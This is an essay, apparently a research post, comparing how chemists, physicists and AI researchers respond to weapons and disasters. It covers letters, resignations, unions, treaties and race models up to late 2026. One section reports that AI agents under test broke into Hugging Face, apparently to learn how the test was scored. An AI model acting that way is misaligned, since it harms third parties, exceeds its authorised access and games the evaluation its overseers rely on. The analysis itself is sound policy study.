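Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. The talks require consensus, so any one military power can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly, where countries vote, has been more willing to act. In December 2024 it backed further consultations by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against a similar resolution in 2025.

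The Geneva negotiators had a mandate to prepare the elements of an agreement before the treaty's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. A new protocol to that treaty takes effect only six months after 20 countries have accepted it. Whatever the delegates agreed, no treaty on autonomous weapons was therefore in force at the start of December, and armies could still legally buy what Anthropic had refused to supply.

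### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No army was involved, and nobody had told the agents to do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

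OpenAI disclosed the incident and called it a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, so it falls well short of a major AI-enabled harm. But it was a public example of AI systems doing serious damage on their own initiative, and people in the industry could react to it without taking a position on any war.

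Later that month more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to give safety and security work time to catch up with AI's capabilities. Vice presidents at Meta and Google supported them. There is no good evidence that the break-in prompted the letter. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) says only that the letter came after OpenAI's disclosure. Researchers had been asking for a slower pace since at least 2023, and an appeal with that many signatures may well have been in preparation before the agents got out. The break-in probably did help to attract signatures and press coverage.

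## What the cases share and what they predict for AI researchers

The AI researchers who resigned or signed letters in 2026 did so before anyone had firmly established that a major AI-enabled harm had occurred, meaning an event with many victims in which an AI system played a necessary part. Chemists after Ypres and physicists after Hiroshima are the closest precedents for what AI researchers might do after such an event. The table compares the cases on the four measures of a norm.

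| Case | Public statements | Work accepted or refused | Societies' lobbying | Law and state practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1915–33 | Haber defended gas; Staudinger warned against it, then softened | Most took part; Born refused | No known stand on gas | Versailles banned German gas; the army went on in secret |
| Britain, 1919–39 | Scientists disagreed in print | Three refused publicly; over 100 advised the War Office | No effective campaign | Renounced first use in 1930; kept research and stocks |
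| United States, 1925 | Leading chemists called gas humane | No known public refusal | Against the Geneva Protocol | No treaty in force; a small army programme |
| United States, 1970–75 | Thousands had petitioned the president in 1967 | Radicals urged chemists to refuse military money, without success | For the Protocol, from 1973 without exceptions | Ratified in 1975; kept its stocks |
| Physicists, 1945–55 | Some protested before Hiroshima, many more after it | Rotblat left; weapons work grew | For civilian and international control | Civilian commission; hydrogen bomb |
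| AI researchers, 2018–26 | Thousands signed letters and pledges | A few resigned; Google dropped one military contract and later signed another | Mostly silent | No treaty on autonomous weapons in force |

In nearly every row, what people said changed more than what work they did, because words cost less than a job.

In both chemistry and physics, most people with the right skills kept working, few refused, and weapons research outlasted every protest. But only the American Chemical Society (ACS) fought a treaty, only the physicists organised a protest before the first use of their weapon, and only chemists ended up with a worldwide ban on making theirs.

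### Most insiders will justify the work

After a major harm, most of the people who built the system will probably defend having built it, as Haber and Fries did. The builders may be sincere. People with strong doubts tend not to join such a project, or they leave early, so most of those still there when the harm occurs already have an answer to the obvious objection.

AI researchers will probably defend their work differently than the gas chemists did. The chemists said their weapon was milder than it looked, a claim that a horrible enough attack could discredit. Many people at AI companies already say their technology could be catastrophic, and they justify building it by arguing that someone more careless would otherwise build it first. If a rival then causes a disaster, they will feel vindicated.

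People argued openly about this in November 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the advice that worried employees should quit and tell the press and governments why. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he wants to leave room for a "plan C", in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He also supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that plan C amounts in practice to the cruder nationalist plan of building powerful AI before the bad guys do.

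That goes a little too far, since a company that used its lead for safety would behave differently from one that didn't. But any lead may be small. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research.

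Anthropic is a partial counterexample. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction. Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that key staff who remained publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Nobody at Edgewood Arsenal seems to have said anything comparable about gas. But since these colleagues stayed, they presumably think something justifies the work, like the scientists at Los Alamos who shared Rotblat's doubts and did not leave with him.

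### Refusals will be few and will rarely stop the work

Whether a refusal stops anything depends on how hard it is to replace the person or company refusing. The War Office could do without Soddy, but when Occidental Chemical refused in 1990 to sell the army an ingredient for nerve agents, the army could not easily find another supplier.

AI researchers once seemed more like Occidental. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, examined their activism from 2013 to 2019 using two theories. The first is that "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs and a policy goal, tend to persuade governments when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach the people in charge, and when they are more united than their opponents. The second, about bargaining, is that employees win when they can hurt their employer without suffering much themselves. AI companies depended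 on rare skills and sold to a public that might turn against them. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind saying in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power".

Belfield also describes a boycott that seems to have worked. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would not collaborate with KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a centre with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories gave up little by joining the boycott, and a university needs outside collaborators. But it isn't clear that KAIST ever planned to build such weapons.

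In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as a "veto player", a group whose agreement is needed for any change. Employees had no such veto by 2026, when Google's management signed an agreement with the Pentagon despite the objections of hundreds of staff. Belfield had warned that a growing supply of trained people and a larger, less close-knit community could weaken researchers' position. He expected the supply to grow, but left open whether demand would keep up and whether the community would stay united.

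A handful of companies now employ most of the leading AI researchers. This should give researchers who refuse military work more power than chemists had, because a few dozen people leaving one laboratory together could seriously damage it. But a handful of executives also decide whether to take that work, and most of the big rivals a researcher could leave for sell to the Pentagon too.

Staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to solve this problem collectively, as Soddy in 1920 wanted scientists to do. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that they will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that lets armies automate killing. Management argues that the law lets a union bargain over matters like hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts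 people work on. A union with the right to refuse projects would be a much better counterexample than any resignation so far.

Quitting and raising the alarm attracts attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in AI risk in the days after Coxon's resignation, but the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown themselves. There is no sign that Coxon's departure slowed Anthropic's research, although Mowshowitz thinks that this approach obviously works.

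A company could also refuse provisionally. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading laboratory stop its research on more capable models, move those researchers to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company would keep its staff and would not wait for others to promise the same, whereas Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to give up the hydrogen bomb only if the Soviet Union promised to do so too. No large AI company is known to have tried Irving's proposal.

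### Whether AI will make refusal pointless

If AI can do the research, resignations may no longer influence a company. Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 suggest that AI had not yet reached that point. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

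There is also evidence against this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. The uncertainty range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads DeepMind, told the Financial Times in November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor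 in the laboratory's recent gains.

Even so, faster research does not necessarily make researchers dispensable. Suppose 100 people steer 880 code changes a month, and better AI doubles how many each of them can handle. If the company still wants only 880 changes, half the staff could resign without delaying anything. If it wants as many as it can get, as a company in a race would, each person now accounts for about 18 changes instead of 9, so the company loses more changes with each resignation than before. The share of changes that need a person could be 88 per cent in both cases, so DeepMind's figure alone cannot show whether researchers are gaining or losing leverage.

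In a race, then, AI may strengthen researchers' bargaining position until it can replace them, and then quickly destroy that position. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, which would help track this change. The decline may have already begun for ordinary tech workers. Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) says that AI in particular has eroded their power. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want to unionise now, before companies claim that researchers are replaceable too.

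### Societies and companies will defend their own institutions

The ACS opposed the Geneva Protocol largely because its leaders had close ties to the Chemical Warfare Service and saw the treaty as an insult to work they were proud of. The physicists' new associations also served their members' interests by fighting the May–Johnson bill, which threatened scientists with prison for breaches of secrecy. But in 1973 the ACS criticised a policy the government was still defending, so a society can oppose powerful institutions once its members no longer depend on them.

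Companies will probably do most of the defending in AI, since no single professional society represents the field. They will probably resist limits on weapons much less than limits on building powerful models, because most of their customers are civilians. The chemical industry gave up weapons work when its reputation suffered, partly because that work had earned it so little.

In September 2026, company heads called for a slowdown, but this is at most a weak counterexample, because a call for everyone to slow down does not bind a company whose rivals carry on. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks.

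### Bans on use will probably come before bans on development

Governments banned the use of gas in 1925 but did not ban its development until 1993. A ban on use did not restrict ordinary factories, and doctors could recognise the victims of a violation.

The main nuclear powers depended on the threat of using the bomb, so they never banned its use. But they could count missiles with satellites, and they later limited warheads and eliminated a whole class of missiles. Banning a weapon's use before restricting the weapon itself is therefore a pattern from chemistry that may not apply elsewhere.

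Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet conclusive. The same model may schedule an army's deliveries and help choose its targets. Even a ban on use would be hard to enforce, because a missile strike looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target.

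*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and judges AI harder to control on most of them. It argues that chemical weapons were fairly easy to give up because they were unreliable and had limited military value. Economic and military competition both drive AI development, so it would continue even if armies lost interest or companies agreed to slow down. The paper's view of gas probably benefits from hindsight, since the ACS insisted in 1925 that gas was effective. But the point about two separate pressures is a good one, and neither gas nor the bomb had a comparable civilian market.

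The distinction between use and development also fails when the harm is an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them, so a ban on using AI in war would not have covered the break-in.

### Military work will continue under the name of defence

At Porton Down, the word "defence" helped ministers answer critics and helped scientists accept the job. The American physicists who built bigger bombs in the 1950s needed the word less, because their government openly wanted the bombs. People are therefore most likely to call weapons work "defence" where the public dislikes the weapon or the law forbids it.

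AI researchers can do plenty of honest defensive work. To stop a model from helping to make a weapon, they must first find out whether it can. But the results also show which models are dangerous and how, and a company or an army can use that knowledge for other ends. Outsiders will find it harder than they did with gas to tell whether the work is defensive, because there may be no stockpile or filling machine to look for. The Cambridge scientists who tested gas-proof rooms in the 1930s avoided this problem by publishing their methods. AI companies could do the same with some of their safety research, but they have commercial reasons not to, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest.

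### A society's reversal will come late

The ACS took 45 years to drop its opposition to the Geneva Protocol, and did so only after the president had acted. One case can't show how long such a reversal usually takes, and the physicists organised within months. But it makes sense that outsiders would move first when a professional society's leaders are close to the institutions being criticised.

AI companies can change course much faster than that, in either direction. Google abandoned its 2018 promise about weapons less than seven years later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that very rapid automation of AI research would leave institutions much less time to adapt, and recommends preparing emergency plans in advance. Even if a professional body reversed its position within five years, governments and companies might already have made the most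 important decisions.

### Whether a disaster would change the incentives

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a race to argue that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", probably wouldn't persuade rivals to cooperate, though many people hope it would. In the model, each player compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. A catastrophe would hurt both players, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison.

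In a simplified example, winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. The winner's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would lower everyone's payoff by 20, an expected loss of 6. After subtracting that loss, winning is worth 4 and losing −6, a difference of 10. If a warning shot convinces both players that the disaster would lower payoffs by 40, winning is worth −2 and losing −12, but the difference is still 10. Both would be better off if neither built the system, but neither gains by stopping alone.

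A warning shot can even strengthen a company's reason to race if the company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the rival's at 30. If a disaster would do 20 units of harm, leading is better by 12 units. If the harm would be 40, leading is better by 14. Plan C relies on this reasoning, and most developers probably believe that they are more careful than their rivals.

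The model leaves out politics, except that governments can change the payoffs, for example by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Governments might do this under public pressure after a disaster. Disasters in chemistry have led both to escalation and to stricter rules. After Ypres, Britain and France retaliated with gas because Germany had gained by using it first. After Bhopal, chemical companies shared a damaged reputation, which gave them a reason to accept expensive rules.

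A shock can also lead people to consider unusual ideas. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that product launches can also be "focusing events", moments when people voice concerns and find allies, and uses ChatGPT as its example. Researchers' norms might therefore change after an impressive release, without any disaster. It is still unclear how often warning shots lead to useful change, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as a question for historical research.

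### Three possible disasters

**An enemy's AI weapon kills thousands of people.** The gas record fits this case best. Britain released chlorine five months after Ypres, and even Soddy, who later refused to help the War Office, had no complaint about what scientists did during the war. American researchers would probably rush to help, and companies would find it very hard to keep limits like Anthropic's. While the danger lasted, refusals would be rarer than in 2026, though they might increase after the war. Any ban would probably cover only the use of such weapons and allow reprisals. The main uncertainty is whether people would believe the evidence that AI was responsible.

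If the researchers' own country had used the weapon, the physicists would be a better guide to how they would react. Letters and resignations would probably follow within days or weeks, and more researchers would join if the war was unpopular or already won. Haber's colleagues, whose country was still at war, did not protest. Secrecy would also hold back a protest today, because the government and the company could say for months that a person had chosen the target. Researchers seem likely to demand human control over targeting, and most contracts seem likely to survive.

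The third possibility is an accident at a company, perhaps one in which AI agents kill people while pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended. The historical record offers the least guidance here, because armies released poison gas deliberately. Developers could not use Haber's excuse that generals decide how to use a weapon. They would be more likely to say that nobody could have foreseen the accident, and warnings from their own staff would count against them. Rules on testing and development would probably come before rules on use. More researchers might also refuse to continue the work, because there would be no enemy to make refusal look disloyal, although companies could point to their rivals as a reason to carry on. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that courts could move faster than any treaty.

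### The objection that there are too few cases

The table has six rows, but four concern chemists, and two of those concern the same society. The physicists were not a fully separate case either, since Franck and Conant had both worked on poison gas. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a short record by adding one success and one failure to the count. If refusals failed to stop the work in both chemistry and physics, the rule gives a 75% chance that they will fail again. Another failure is therefore far from certain, even before allowing for how AI differs.

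The choice of cases is also biased. Gas and the bomb are famous because scientists built them. A field whose members refused early enough might have produced no weapon, and so left no history to compare. In 1974, molecular biologists agreed to pause some gene-splicing experiments until they had discussed the risks. The pause was short and concerned safety rather than war, but it shows that scientists can sometimes agree to stop.

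Hatz argues that analogies can be useful even between very different technologies, because they supply concepts, draw attention to policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires a forecast. Fujimoto and Benz rely on the nuclear analogy partly because AI researchers already know it, and they leave out chemical weapons treaties to keep their argument simple. That is reasonable in a short paper, but researchers' familiarity with the nuclear analogy isn't evidence that it fits AI.

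The predictions deserve more trust where their mechanisms can be checked directly in AI. For example, hiring records and research budgets can help show whether employers can replace people who refuse military work. The vote in London will also provide some evidence. If DeepMind's staff win a right to refuse military projects and Google then has to give up a contract because too few people will work on it, the prediction about refusals will have failed its first good test.
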